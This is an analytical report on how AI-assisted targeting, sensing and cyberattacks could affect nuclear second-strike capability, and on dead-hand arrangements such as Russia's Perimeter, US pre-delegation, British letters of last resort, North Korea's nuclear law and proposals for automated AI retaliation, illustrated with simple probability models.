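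The school strike also shows that targeting at speed can go wrong. O'Connor writes that media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, although the Pentagon had not released its findings. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear-armed state could act on outdated intelligence and bomb a garage that a missile launcher had left the day before.

### Why Iran says little about nuclear-armed states

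Iran's forces kept fighting after its leaders were killed, and launched missiles and drones across the Middle East for days after the first strike. In the mid-2000s the Revolutionary Guards had begun to plan for the loss of Tehran, and a later commander, Mohammad Ali Jafari, divided their command into 31 cells that could fight on alone. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) notes that Iran quickly replaced its dead officials, and that Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader. O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in November, despite a deal to halt the war in June.

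Delegation meant that units could carry out attacks the leadership had not chosen. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that an attack on a port in Oman "was not our choice" and that isolated units were following general instructions given in advance. NDTV's *Oman Not Our Choice* notes the Associated Press's caution that this may have been an excuse, as Tehran was trying to calm its neighbours.

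The attackers could accept this outcome because Iran had no nuclear weapons. If even one of those cells had held a usable nuclear missile, the same operation might have led to the destruction of an Israeli or American city. The attackers also did not need to know at once whether the strike had worked. According to Al-Monitor's *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (2026), Iranian officials first insisted that Khamenei had survived, and state television confirmed his death only on the morning of 1 March. Against a nuclear-armed state, the attacker might have only minutes to find out whether a second wave was necessary.

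Iran's resilience does not prove that a nuclear-armed state would retaliate successfully either. Governments usually keep much tighter control of nuclear warheads than of ordinary missiles, and 31 cells without warheads or codes could not launch a nuclear reply. Hiding a successor does not fully solve the problem. A leader who stays off every network is hard to find. According to Ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026), Israeli and US intelligence were still trying in August to find out where Mojtaba Khamenei was. But a leader this isolated may also be unable to issue an order within minutes.

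### The case that AI could expose an arsenal

AI would weaken deterrence more if it could also find the weapons. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been cost. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford hundreds of radar satellites to watch mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived the strike. A rival without the same technology would pay more for each new missile than the leader would pay to defeat it.

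Attacks on weapons and attacks on command also reinforce each other. With 20 independent paths and *b* at 0.9, an order gets through 88% of the time. If the chance that enough weapons survive is 95%, the chance of retaliation is about 83%. If AI raised *b* to 0.95 and cut the weapons' chance of survival to 50%, the chance of retaliation would fall to 32%, even though neither attack would be close to perfect. That is still a terrible risk for the attacker, but a leader who expected to be attacked anyway might take it.

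Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller fall in costs than he predicts. He cites the accounts of two space launch companies, where research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales make up another 21% to 22%. If AI eliminated all of these costs, 31% to 51% of the original cost would remain, making rockets two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to remove at least two thirds of production costs. Pimpale argues that components are expensive partly because of the engineering behind them. A satellite's star tracker, for example, may cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Cheaper engineering could therefore close some of the gap, but factories, fuel and test sites would still cost money.

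The forecast also depends on the rival falling far behind. Russian and Chinese military planners have been adapting to better American sensors and precision weapons for years. A workshop summarised by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that leaders in both countries generally think the strategic balance is shifting in their favour.

### Mobile launchers

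Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases in a crisis. Drones could watch these launchers for long periods, and software could combine drone video, radar images and intercepted signals quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes this possibility but argues that locating a launcher is not enough to destroy it. The attacker must track all the launchers at once, pass on their positions and hit them before they move.

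The area an attacker must search grows with the square of the delay between sighting a launcher and striking it. Suppose a launcher drives at 30 km an hour, analysts need 10 minutes to process a sighting, and a missile needs 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 km, an area of about 1,260 square km. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 4 km, the attacker needs at least 25 warheads to cover that area. If AI cut processing to one minute, the attacker would still need about 15, because the flight time would not change. If a weapon were also already circling five minutes away, one would be enough. Roads and terrain would narrow the search in practice, but the comparison shows that AI helps most when weapons are already close to their targets.

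In ChinaTalk's discussion, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council, suggests that one such weapon, a conventional drone loitering in the region, could replace the two or three nuclear warheads that the United States might otherwise need for one launcher. Drones over the interior of Russia or China would have to survive air defences, and their arrival would warn the defender.

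Destroying nearly all the launchers would still not be enough. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, an average of five would survive. At 99%, the average would be one, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 37%. If the defender added 300 convincing decoys, the attacker would have to hit four times as many targets or learn to tell the decoys from the launchers. AI might help tell them apart, but software trained on peacetime patterns could fail when crews changed their routes, hid under cover or sent decoys along roads that real launchers normally used.

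Better tracking would threaten some countries more than others. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* judges that China's missile submarines, which are much noisier than American and Russian ones, would probably not survive a determined hunt. In a crisis they would have to stay in protected waters, from which their newest missiles cannot reach most of the United States. China also has few bombers suited to nuclear retaliation, so it relies heavily on mobile missiles. A moderate improvement in finding those missiles could therefore matter more to China than to the United States, which keeps its land-based missiles in silos and much of its force at sea.

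### Submarines and the physics of the ocean

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Experts have suggested that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they leave for patrol, with AI picking out their faint signals from the noise of the sea. Pimpale adds that satellite radar can sometimes see the wake of a moving submarine, and that laser pulses might detect a stationary one at depths of up to 200 metres.

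Water limits both methods. If a pulse of light loses a fraction *K* of its strength per metre, the share that survives a trip down to depth *d* and back is roughly

*e*^(−2*Kd*)

In very clear water, with *K* at 0.03 per metre, about six millionths of the light would remain after travelling down to 200 metres and back. With *K* at 0.1, the share would be about four parts in a billion billion. Only a small part of that light would reflect towards the satellite. Better software can separate a weak signal from noise, but it can't recover light that doesn't reach the sensor. Clouds would block the laser altogether.

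A single sighting also goes out of date quickly. A submarine moving at five knots can travel about 220 km in a day, so a day after a sighting it could be anywhere in an area the size of England and Wales. An attacker would need underwater drones to follow it continuously. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that such drones would have to be quiet and carry enough power for long missions. They would also have difficulty reporting what they found, since most radio waves do not travel far through seawater. Watching even British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known chokepoints, would require so many sensors that progress in batteries and miniature electronics would matter as well as AI.

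The former officials in the ChinaTalk discussion disagree about how long submarines will remain hidden. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and thinks governments cannot rely on concealment over the next five to ten years, because AI will be able to find something hundreds of feet long from much weaker signals. Vaddi does not think the oceans will become transparent soon, and he expects navies to use AI to hide submarines as well as to find them. But he says even a 10% increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces.

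A thought experiment in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), shows why McGuire's concern is hard to dismiss. Suppose that by 2030 AI made undersea sensing improve ten times faster than it does today. By 2040, navies would have made a century's progress at today's rate, and the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and faster research would not remove the physical limits on sensing. But a submarine's construction and service span decades, so its designers have to plan for sensors that nobody has invented yet.

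### Cyberattacks on command systems

A cyberattack could block orders without destroying anything. Guests interviewed on a podcast by Luisa Rodriguez, who work on AI and nuclear deterrence, list disabling NC3 as a way to undermine a second strike, separate from finding the weapons and building better missile defences. In the path model, a cyberattack would mainly raise *s*, the chance of a shared failure. If all 20 paths used the same faulty software and AI gave the attacker a 50% chance of exploiting it, the strike's chance of success would rise from 12% to 56%, even if the physical attack on each path were no more effective.

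Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take full control of a rival's warning system, but he expects AI that finds software flaws to help an attacker confuse or delay it. AI tools inside the command system could create more vulnerabilities, for instance by accepting faked images or reports as real. Vaddi thinks outside experts may focus too much on this danger, since AI has played little part in decisions about nuclear use. McGuire notes that AI can also detect false information.

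An attacker would struggle to know whether the cyberattack would work, because testing it on the real network could reveal it. The defender might also repair the flaw at any time, which could tempt the attacker to use the cyberattack early in a crisis. Radios and cables that do not depend on the same software would still carry an order. A sudden loss of communications could also alert the defender before the missiles arrived.

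States may come to fear these methods before the methods work. Government Executive (2018) reported on workshops by RAND, which warned that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles could undermine a state's sense of security. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that the most vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may be the most tempted to automate.

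## Systems built to retaliate after the leadership is killed

The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and North Korea have decided in advance what their nuclear forces should do if their leaders die. Most of their arrangements leave the last step to a person, although a retired Russian general claims his country's system can also work without one.

### How Perimeter works

Writers use the name Perimeter either for a set of rockets that broadcast launch orders when other links have failed, or for the whole Soviet and Russian arrangement for retaliating without the leadership, which is what most people mean by the Dead Hand. Podvig prefers the narrower meaning and calls Perimeter "just a communication system" in The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). That is a fair description of the rockets, but the argument about automation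 is mostly about the rules for firing them.

After a warning, leaders first issue the preliminary command, which makes a launch possible without ordering one. Command posts around the country then wait for a launch order from the central command post. If the leaders survive and decide to retaliate, they give the order themselves.

If they don't, a reserve command post may act alone. The Insider lists three conditions for this. The system must confirm that it has lost contact with the president, who is Russia's supreme commander-in-chief. It must also detect nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Finally, the president must have approved this form of retaliation beforehand, and the preliminary command appears to include that approval. The post can then use its own authorisation codes.

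It is unclear how much freedom the officers in the post have at that moment. TSN's *«Мертвая рука» Путина*, a Ukrainian summary of the Dossier Center's research, describes a Soviet operator who had to assess the situation and confirm the next step, partly to reduce the risk of an accidental launch. Podvig imagines someone deep in a mountain who turns a key when a red light comes on. The operator in TSN's account could refuse if something looked wrong, while the one Podvig imagines mostly carries out a launch already determined by the leader's decision and the sensor readings.

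The order then goes out by every link that still works, including the command rockets. These carry a radio transmitter in place of a warhead, and they broadcast the launch order and the necessary codes to the forces below as they fly over the country. An attacker can bomb antennas on the ground, but would have only minutes to stop a rocket in flight. Height also gives the transmitter a long reach. At 1,000 km, for example, it would have a direct line to receivers up to about 3,300 km away, and it would cover more ground as it flew.

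Even in Podvig's account, missiles in surviving silos launch automatically when they receive the signal. Their crews don't need to act, so the last people who could stop a mistaken launch are in the command post. Later versions of the rockets that send the signal can also send orders to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. Actualno's *Денят на Страшния съд*, a Bulgarian report, traces these rockets from a Soviet silo-based missile to two mobile types, Gorn and Sirena. A Russian deputy defence minister said in 2019 that the military planned a new mobile version, Sirena-M.

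### Whether Perimeter was ever fully automatic

Soviet planners considered something close to the machine that popular accounts often describe, which would fire the whole Russian arsenal by itself. In one early design, leaders would have activated the system in advance, and the command rockets would have taken off unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The designers abandoned this design because they feared that nobody could stop the process once it had begun.

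The idea came up again in 1985, when an internal Communist Party document complained that a proposal for automatic retaliation was receiving too little attention. Podvig takes the complaint as evidence that the Soviet Union did not run the system automatically at the time. Even under that proposal, leaders would have switched the system to automatic only during a crisis. Podvig presumes they would have done this by issuing the preliminary command when the crisis began and telling the adversary about it.

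The best evidence for a fully automatic mode comes from Victor Khalin, a retired major-general who helped modernise the system after 2005. He writes that it can now operate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In Russian military usage, an automated system performs many steps itself but waits for an operator to confirm the last one, while an automatic system proceeds without confirmation. Podvig replies that this capability is not entirely new and existed in the 1980s. This seems to contradict his 2006 judgement that the Soviet Union never built an automatic doomsday machine, and his statement that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. His statements are consistent if the command posts could complete the sequence without an operator but the leadership never chose to run them that way, and if he meant only the rockets when he denied an automatic response. Khalin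 describes what the equipment can do, but no public source establishes which mode Russia would use in a war.

Podvig doubts that it matters much at this stage whether an operator or a circuit triggers the launch, if a launch follows whenever the conditions are met. His worry about automated warning extends to the decision to issue the preliminary command. But one of his examples suggests that people further down the chain of command can catch errors. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who later wrote about nuclear command, recalled that the headquarters of the Rocket Forces once issued a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, because the others recognised the error.

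A rough formula shows how much each safeguard contributes. In a given crisis, let *p* be the chance that leaders issue a preliminary command without being under attack, *c* the chance that the command post loses contact with them for an innocent reason, *x* the chance that sensors report nuclear explosions that did not happen, and *h* the chance that the officers go ahead anyway. If these are independent,

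P(mistaken launch) = *p* × *c* × *x* × *h*

With invented values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.001 and 0.5, the risk is one in ten million. If leaders issue the preliminary command at the start of every crisis, as the 1985 proposal seems to have implied, that raises *p* from 0.01 to 1 and the risk to one in 100,000. Removing the officers as well doubles the risk to one in 50,000. On these numbers, the decision about when to arm the system affects the risk far more than whether officers remain in it, which supports Podvig's view.

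The assumption of independence is weak, because an accidental nuclear explosion near the capital could both trigger the sensors and cut off the leaders. If such an accident had a one in 1,000 chance of happening during the crisis and a 50% chance of breaking contact, an armed system with no officers involved would have a one in 2,000 risk of launching by mistake. An officer could greatly reduce that risk by asking why an enemy would attack with a single warhead.

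### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

On 26 September 2026 the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, an independent Russian investigative group, published a joint investigation into one of these command posts. The post, which the Russian military calls Object 1335, is inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), journalists collected more than two million procurement documents from a public Russian database during 2024, including thousands of orders for the site placed between 2018 and 2024.

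The orders suggest a very large project. The investigators found about 20,000 tonnes of steel and at least 24 underground chambers, with the main and emergency exits about 2.5 km apart. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021, and satellite images show large heaps of rock outside the mountain. LB.ua's *Росія модернізує підземний комплекс* (2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that the military bought about 5 megawatts of refrigeration in 2019. The journalists suggest that it could cool communications and computing equipment, but it is not possible to tell from the purchase what that equipment does.

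Articles by Russian officers link the site to Perimeter. Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way there to put Perimeter's automation system on trial duty. Colonel Yuri Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had entered full combat duty in 2023 after years of trials. In 2026, Khalin wrote that the site had the "technical capability" for an automatic retaliatory strike. Danwatch concluded that Russia had reactivated a system that military analysts had believed dormant for decades.

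Podvig accepts that Russia completed a significant upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody had ever switched the system off. He relies on a poster, found by the Dossier Center, about the history of the military unit that runs the bunker. In the late 1970s, planners proposed a command post with "absolute" protection, and construction began in 1982. They chose this mountain partly because radio waves pass through its rock, so antennas can work from deep inside. Podvig also notes that the Dossier Center's article, which quotes him, avoided saying that the system had been reactivated.

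Podvig is probably right that the bunker never closed, since the poster shows continuous operation and Andreyev's date could mark when new equipment entered service. He has weaker evidence for his second claim, that the modernisation has not changed the principles of Russian nuclear command. He argues that nothing suggests a change, but purchases of steel and cable would look much the same whether the final launch order came from an officer or an automated system. Podvig also sees no sign of paranoia in the project, because any nuclear-armed state needs a command system that can survive an attack. A stronger bunker may reduce the need for automation, since its staff would be more likely to survive long enough to decide whether to retaliate.

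### American aircraft, rockets and pre-delegation

The United States relied more on keeping a commander alive. From February 1961 until July 1990, the US Air Force kept a command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times with a general on board. If an attack destroyed Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska, the general could take over the command's forces. From the late 1960s, officers on these aircraft could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the underground crews could not.

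American command rockets came before the Soviet ones. By the late 1960s, a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri carried radio transmitters in place of warheads, so that they could broadcast a recorded order to nuclear forces across a wide area. They stayed in service until 1991. Their order would have gone to crews, who still had to check it and carry it out, whereas the Soviet signal could fire a silo missile directly.

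A surviving general also needed authority to act. In 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower approved advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and detailed instructions reached a small group of senior commanders by the end of 1959. They could order retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States if they could not reach the president. They could also use nuclear weapons to defend American forces when an attack left no time to consult him. The second permission depended heavily on a commander's judgement, and LeMay's remarks about striking Soviet bombers on the ground show how broadly one commander might have interpreted it.

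For a time the United States also had something closer to an automatic order. According to notes of an October 1968 White House meeting, published by the National Security Archive in 2012, instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing. The instructions made no exception for a conventional or accidental attack. No machine was involved, but officers who followed them could have started a nuclear war with a country that had not attacked. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers considered the instructions dangerous, and he approved changes that allowed a limited response.

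The US government has kept secret how long its pre-delegation lasted and whether any of it survives. Pre-delegation differs from the AI-based system that Lowther and McGiffin propose because a commander with advance authority can still decide not to fire.

### British letters of last resort

Britain depends on a small number of missile submarines and has kept at least one on patrol at all times since 1969. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four submarines. Each letter is kept in a safe on board, and the commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

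In the letter, the prime minister can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, to hold fire, to join an ally's forces or to use their own judgement. Only the last option is full pre-delegation. If the instruction is to retaliate, the prime minister made that decision before dying, and the commander has to judge whether the conditions for opening the letter have been met. British submarines have no locks that require a code from shore, so the crew could launch without outside help.

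A submarine commander has much more time to decide than the staff of a command post under attack. The submarine is hard to find, and British missiles have normally been at several days' notice to fire since the 1990s. The commander can listen for naval signals and ordinary broadcasts for as long as necessary. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. A long radio silence might have a cause other than a nuclear attack, such as a fault on board or a cyberattack on transmitters, but the commander has time to investigate.

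### What North Korea has enacted

News reports have confused two North Korean texts on this subject. The first is the law on nuclear forces policy, which parliament passed on 8 September 2022, according to IFANS's *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*. Under the law, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an operation plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack places the nuclear command system "in danger". Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the clause as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike, which South Korea and the United States had simulated in joint exercises.

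The second text is the constitution that parliament amended on 23 March 2026. South Korea's unification ministry released a copy in May, and North Korea posted its own version on Naenara, a state website, on 10 or 11 November. The Korea Times' *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (2026) found the two versions largely identical. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* notes a few missing passages, but they concern the cabinet and lay judges.

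In the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), Article 89 of North Korea's constitution gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, a post held by Kim Jong Un. He "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The article does not mention an automatic strike or name any event that would trigger one.

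The automatic clause is therefore in the nuclear policy law, not the constitution. In May 2026, IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* described a "constitutional 'dead hand' mechanism" while quoting the nuclear policy law. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* made the same mistake. Both reports refer to a revised or updated Article 3, but the wording they quote is almost the same as the 2022 text, so it is not evidence of a new rule.

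The automatic clause is more than three years older than the attack on Tehran, which also weakens the popular explanation that North Korea was reacting to the killing of Iran's leaders. The historian Andrei Lankov told The News International that the killings had been a "wake-up call" for North Korea. They may have influenced the decision to add a power to delegate, since the constitution came only 23 days after Khamenei's death.

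### A machine or a standing order

Apart from the word "automatically", which suggests a system like Perimeter, North Korea's 2022 law indicates that people would carry out the retaliation. A state nuclear command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, is to assist him from decision to execution. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) concludes that the clause probably refers to an order prepared in advance, under which crews would fire available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets. Surviving officials would pass the order on quickly, without reviewing it. Such an order would resemble the American instructions of the 1960s. The law provides no technical details, so some step in the process could still be automated.

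Such an order suits a ruler who does not want to name a successor or trust his generals, because Kim makes the decision himself and gives no one else discretion. But according to the analysis, he would probably keep tight physical control of the weapons, perhaps by storing warheads and missiles separately under different chains of command. He would then have to order crews to assemble and disperse the weapons before an attack. If a surprise strike killed him before he did so, the standing order might reach units that had nothing ready to fire. Fear of this could push him to ready his forces, or use them, early in a crisis.

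The North Korean clause also has a looser trigger than Perimeter, which requires nuclear explosions and a loss of contact. The clause requires only that an attack endanger the command system, so a conventional missile strike on a headquarters could qualify, and perhaps a cyberattack. The law separately permits nuclear use when an attack on the leadership seems imminent, so Kim could claim legal grounds to strike before any weapon had landed.

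Specialists disagree about what Article 89 adds. The Institute for the Study of War regards it as the first North Korean text to mention delegating nuclear authority, and says it may be a response to the difficulty of commanding scattered mobile missiles. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article most likely puts existing plans in writing, and that the 2022 law already included devolved authority. This conflicts with 38 North's 2022 analysis, which found nothing in the law to suggest that a successor would receive launch authority. The quoted clauses support the 2022 analysis, because the law describes a plan to be carried out and only the constitution mentions delegating the power to decide.

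Park Won-gon, a specialist on North Korea at Ewha Womans University, told Kwon (2026) in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* that the new framework could let a nuclear response go ahead automatically even if Kim were unable to decide. That could happen if Kim had already delegated his authority or if officers carried out the standing order, but Article 89 alone does not make the response automatic. In 2022, analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that delegating authority to lower commanders in a crisis could lead to a catastrophic miscalculation.

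### Triggers, decisions and possible errors

The table compares the arrangements by how a launch would come about. It leaves out airborne command posts and American command rockets, which carry orders but do not determine when someone may give them.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who decides | What could set it off wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, as Podvig describes it | A preliminary command, loss of contact with the leadership and nuclear explosions on home territory | The leader in advance, then officers in a command post | A mistaken preliminary command, followed by an accidental explosion that also cuts communications |
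| Automatic Soviet design, abandoned | Activation in advance, then no order to stop within a set time | The leader, in advance | A stop order that fails to arrive |
| US pre-delegation from the 1950s | An attack that leaves no time or no way to reach the president | Senior commanders | A commander who misreads events or stretches the authority |
| US instructions before October 1968 | An attack while the president is dead or missing | The president in advance, with officers carrying out the order | A conventional or accidental attack |
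| British letters of last resort | A submarine commander's conclusion that the government no longer exists | The prime minister by letter, or the commander if the letter says so | A long communications failure that looks like national destruction |
| North Korea's 2022 law | An attack that endangers the nuclear command system | Kim in advance, with officials passing on the order | A limited conventional strike or a cyberattack that officials mistake for decapitation |
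| Article 89 of North Korea's 2026 constitution | No stated trigger; Kim may delegate when he chooses | The state nuclear command organisation, once Kim has delegated | Early delegation in a crisis, followed by a misjudgement |

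## The case for automated retaliation as a deterrent to decapitation

Most arrangements for retaliating after the leadership is dead still depend on a survivor choosing to act. An attacker who kills a rival's leaders is counting on nobody doing so, and that plan fails if a machine launches the missiles anyway. The political scientist Nathan Orlando opposes such machines but considers the certainty of retaliation their main advantage. In his account, which RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarises, the strikes go ahead even if part of the command system has stopped working.

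### Four responses to shorter warning times

Lowther and McGiffin, who have both taught nuclear strategy at US military institutions, made the American case for automated retaliation in 2019. They start from attack-time compression, the shrinking time leaders have to respond to an attack, and consider three other solutions before turning to AI.

The United States could build a stronger second strike, so that it could absorb a surprise attack and then decide what to do. This might mean replacing missiles in silos with missiles that move by road and rail. Lowther and McGiffin object that the plan means accepting the deaths of many Americans, and perhaps of the leadership, in the first strike. It would also require radical changes to a modernisation programme expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

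Another possibility is pre-emption, in which the United States would improve its intelligence on enemy preparations and strike first when an attack seemed imminent. The article calls this contrary to American values, but perhaps more acceptable than the destruction of American society.

Washington could also put its rivals under equal time pressure by placing missiles near their borders and coasts. The hope is that the shared danger would lead all sides to negotiate, which is how Lowther and McGiffin explain the 1987 treaty that eliminated the Pershing II. The plan would fail if one nuclear power, such as China, refused to take part.

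Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option is a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to particular attacks, and software would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They stress that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. They also admit a serious difficulty, which is that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot practise nuclear war in the same way. They therefore expect a narrow system that picks among planned options to be easier to build than one that learns for itself.

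The article does not insist on AI, which is one of its four possible solutions, and its conclusion says that choosing among them is not the main concern. After a wave of criticism, Lowther (2019) repeated in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that AI was only one of the four.

### Choosing the response in peacetime

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by the same two writers in War on the Rocks five years later, is more definite. Soon after taking office, the president would work through a range of possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would store these choices and run in one of two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and show the president the stored response that best fitted the attack, but the president would still decide. In automatic mode, it would match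 the attack to the closest stored response and authorise the launch itself.

In a crisis, the president could switch retaliation from manual to automatic and tell the adversary. The Soviet proposal of 1985, as Podvig interprets it, would have worked similarly. Lowther describes how this changes the order of steps. Today the command system must detect an attack, decide how to respond and then direct the response. Under automatic retaliation, the president would decide before any attack was detected.

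The argument for deciding in advance is that presidents are badly prepared to decide during an attack. The 2024 War on the Rocks article points out that the president does not take part in the regular command exercises, and so would have no practice at making the most important decision of the presidency in less than ten minutes. Working through the scenarios in advance would probably help, but the president could do that in manual mode or by joining the exercises.

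Automatic mode is harder to defend. A president choosing a response in peacetime would not know why an attack had come, what had happened in the preceding weeks or whether the attacker had made a mistake. A stored response can therefore fit the situation badly. Until Johnson revised them in 1968, American instructions called for attacking both the Soviet Union and China, whichever of them was responsible. In manual mode, the president could reject a response that didn't fit. Lowther and McGiffin would require several algorithms of different designs to agree before data moved forward, which protects against misread sensors but not against a stored choice that no longer makes sense.

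They say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because the president writes the list of responses. The president would control what is on the list, but in automatic mode the machine would decide that an attack was under way and which response applied to it. A president would otherwise have to make those judgements in the few minutes available.

### How much a machine adds to deterrence

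Suppose an attacker gains *G* if it strikes and no retaliation follows, and loses *L* if retaliation comes. If the chance of retaliation is *r*, the attacker can expect to gain

(1 − *r*)*G* − *rL*

This is negative, so that attacking is worse than doing nothing, when

*r* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

With illustrative values of 1 for *G* and 20 for *L*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attacker that stands to lose far more than it could gain.

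Now let *s* be the chance that surviving people retaliate, and *a* the chance that a machine does so if they cannot. Then

*r* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*

The table shows the effect of a machine that works 80% of the time. The last two columns give the smallest gain that would make an attack worthwhile when *L* is 20.

| Chance that people retaliate | Chance of retaliation with the machine added | Gain needed without the machine | Gain needed with it |
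|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 81% | 0.6 | 83 |
| 50% | 90% | 20 | 180 |
| 90% | 98% | 180 | 980 |

In every row, the machine cuts the chance of an unanswered attack by four-fifths. But an attacker with just 1 to gain would change its mind only in the top row. In the bottom row, the chance of retaliation without the machine was already almost 19 times the threshold, so the attacker had no reason to strike.

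*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game theory paper mainly about competition to build advanced AI, uses a similar condition for a nuclear standoff but adds a fixed cost for attacking, which makes deterrence slightly easier. A cost of 0.3 would lower the threshold from about 5% to about 3%.

Fear of being attacked has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The 5% threshold assumes that an attacker who holds back loses nothing, but a government that expects to be attacked may see waiting as dangerous. If its expected loss from waiting is *F*, the threshold becomes (*G* + *F*) / (*G* + *L*). For a government that saw a 30% chance of suffering a strike in which it would lose 20, *F* would be 6 and the threshold would rise to 33%. The state in the bottom row would still deter it without a machine. If the government were certain that a strike was coming whatever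 it did, *F* would equal *L*, the threshold would be 100%, and no machine could deter it.

### Secure arsenals and vulnerable ones

A state with submarines at sea is probably closer to the bottom row, so automation offers it little. That conclusion is weakest on command, which submarines do little to protect. If Blair is right about how quickly the American network would collapse, 90% may be too high for the United States. But even a 50% chance of retaliation would be ten times the basic threshold. Automation would be decisive only if an attack silenced almost everyone before any order got out.

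The top row is closer to the case of a state with a small arsenal and only one leader who can order its use. Killing that leader might make retaliation very unlikely, and a machine could restore most of the deterrent. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) predict in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that governments confident of their second strike will see few advantages in risky automation, while those that fear losing it will accept more risk of accidents. They also find that American officials worry first about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack, because they doubt that their forces could survive one.

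The 81% figure also depends on why *s* is low. Suppose it is 3% because the leader has a 10% chance of being able to give the order and the weapons have a 30% chance of surviving. A machine that gave the order in 80% of the cases where the leader could not would raise the chance of retaliation to about 25%, and even a perfect machine could not raise it above 30%. That is still enough to deter the attacker in the example, but a leader who feared a more determined attacker might prefer to spend the money on hiding the missiles.

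The extra retaliation in the formula need not come from a machine. Where *s* is 3%, a machine that worked only 2% of the time would lift the total just past the threshold, and so would a deputy outside the capital with a similar chance of getting an order through. Some leaders will prefer the machine because they do not trust deputies. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that automation could appeal to a regime that fears a coup, since it lets a few trusted people keep control of the weapons. Those people would have to include the technicians, who could sabotage the machine or switch it on without permission.

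Guaranteed retaliation could also make such a regime bolder. In War on the Rocks in 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz describe both Perimeter and the system Lowther and McGiffin propose as fundamentally defensive, but they think a state could also use automated nuclear systems for offensive aims. A leader who no longer feared decapitation might, for example, seize a neighbour's territory and rely on the threat of automated retaliation to deter stronger powers from intervening.

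### Firing on warning or after explosions

A warning-triggered machine launches when sensors indicate incoming missiles. An explosion-triggered machine launches only after nuclear weapons have exploded on its country's territory and it has lost contact with the leadership. Both count as automated retaliation and fit the formula, but they rely on different evidence and protect different weapons.

In automatic mode, Lowther and McGiffin's system would be triggered by warning of an attack. Field (2019) noted in *Strangelove redux* that their original proposal would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before launching. Such a system could launch the silo-based missiles before they were destroyed, but it would act without physical proof that an attack had taken place.

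Perimeter is the main model for an explosion-triggered machine, although in most accounts people take the last step. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that if the system detected an explosion but its links to the General Staff still worked, it waited between 15 minutes and an hour for further signs of attack. If there were none, it shut down, on the assumption that someone in authority was still alive. Horowitz and colleagues instead describe a system that would hand over authority at the end of the waiting period unless it received an order to halt. Under that version, a leader who was alive but slow to respond could lose control of the decision.

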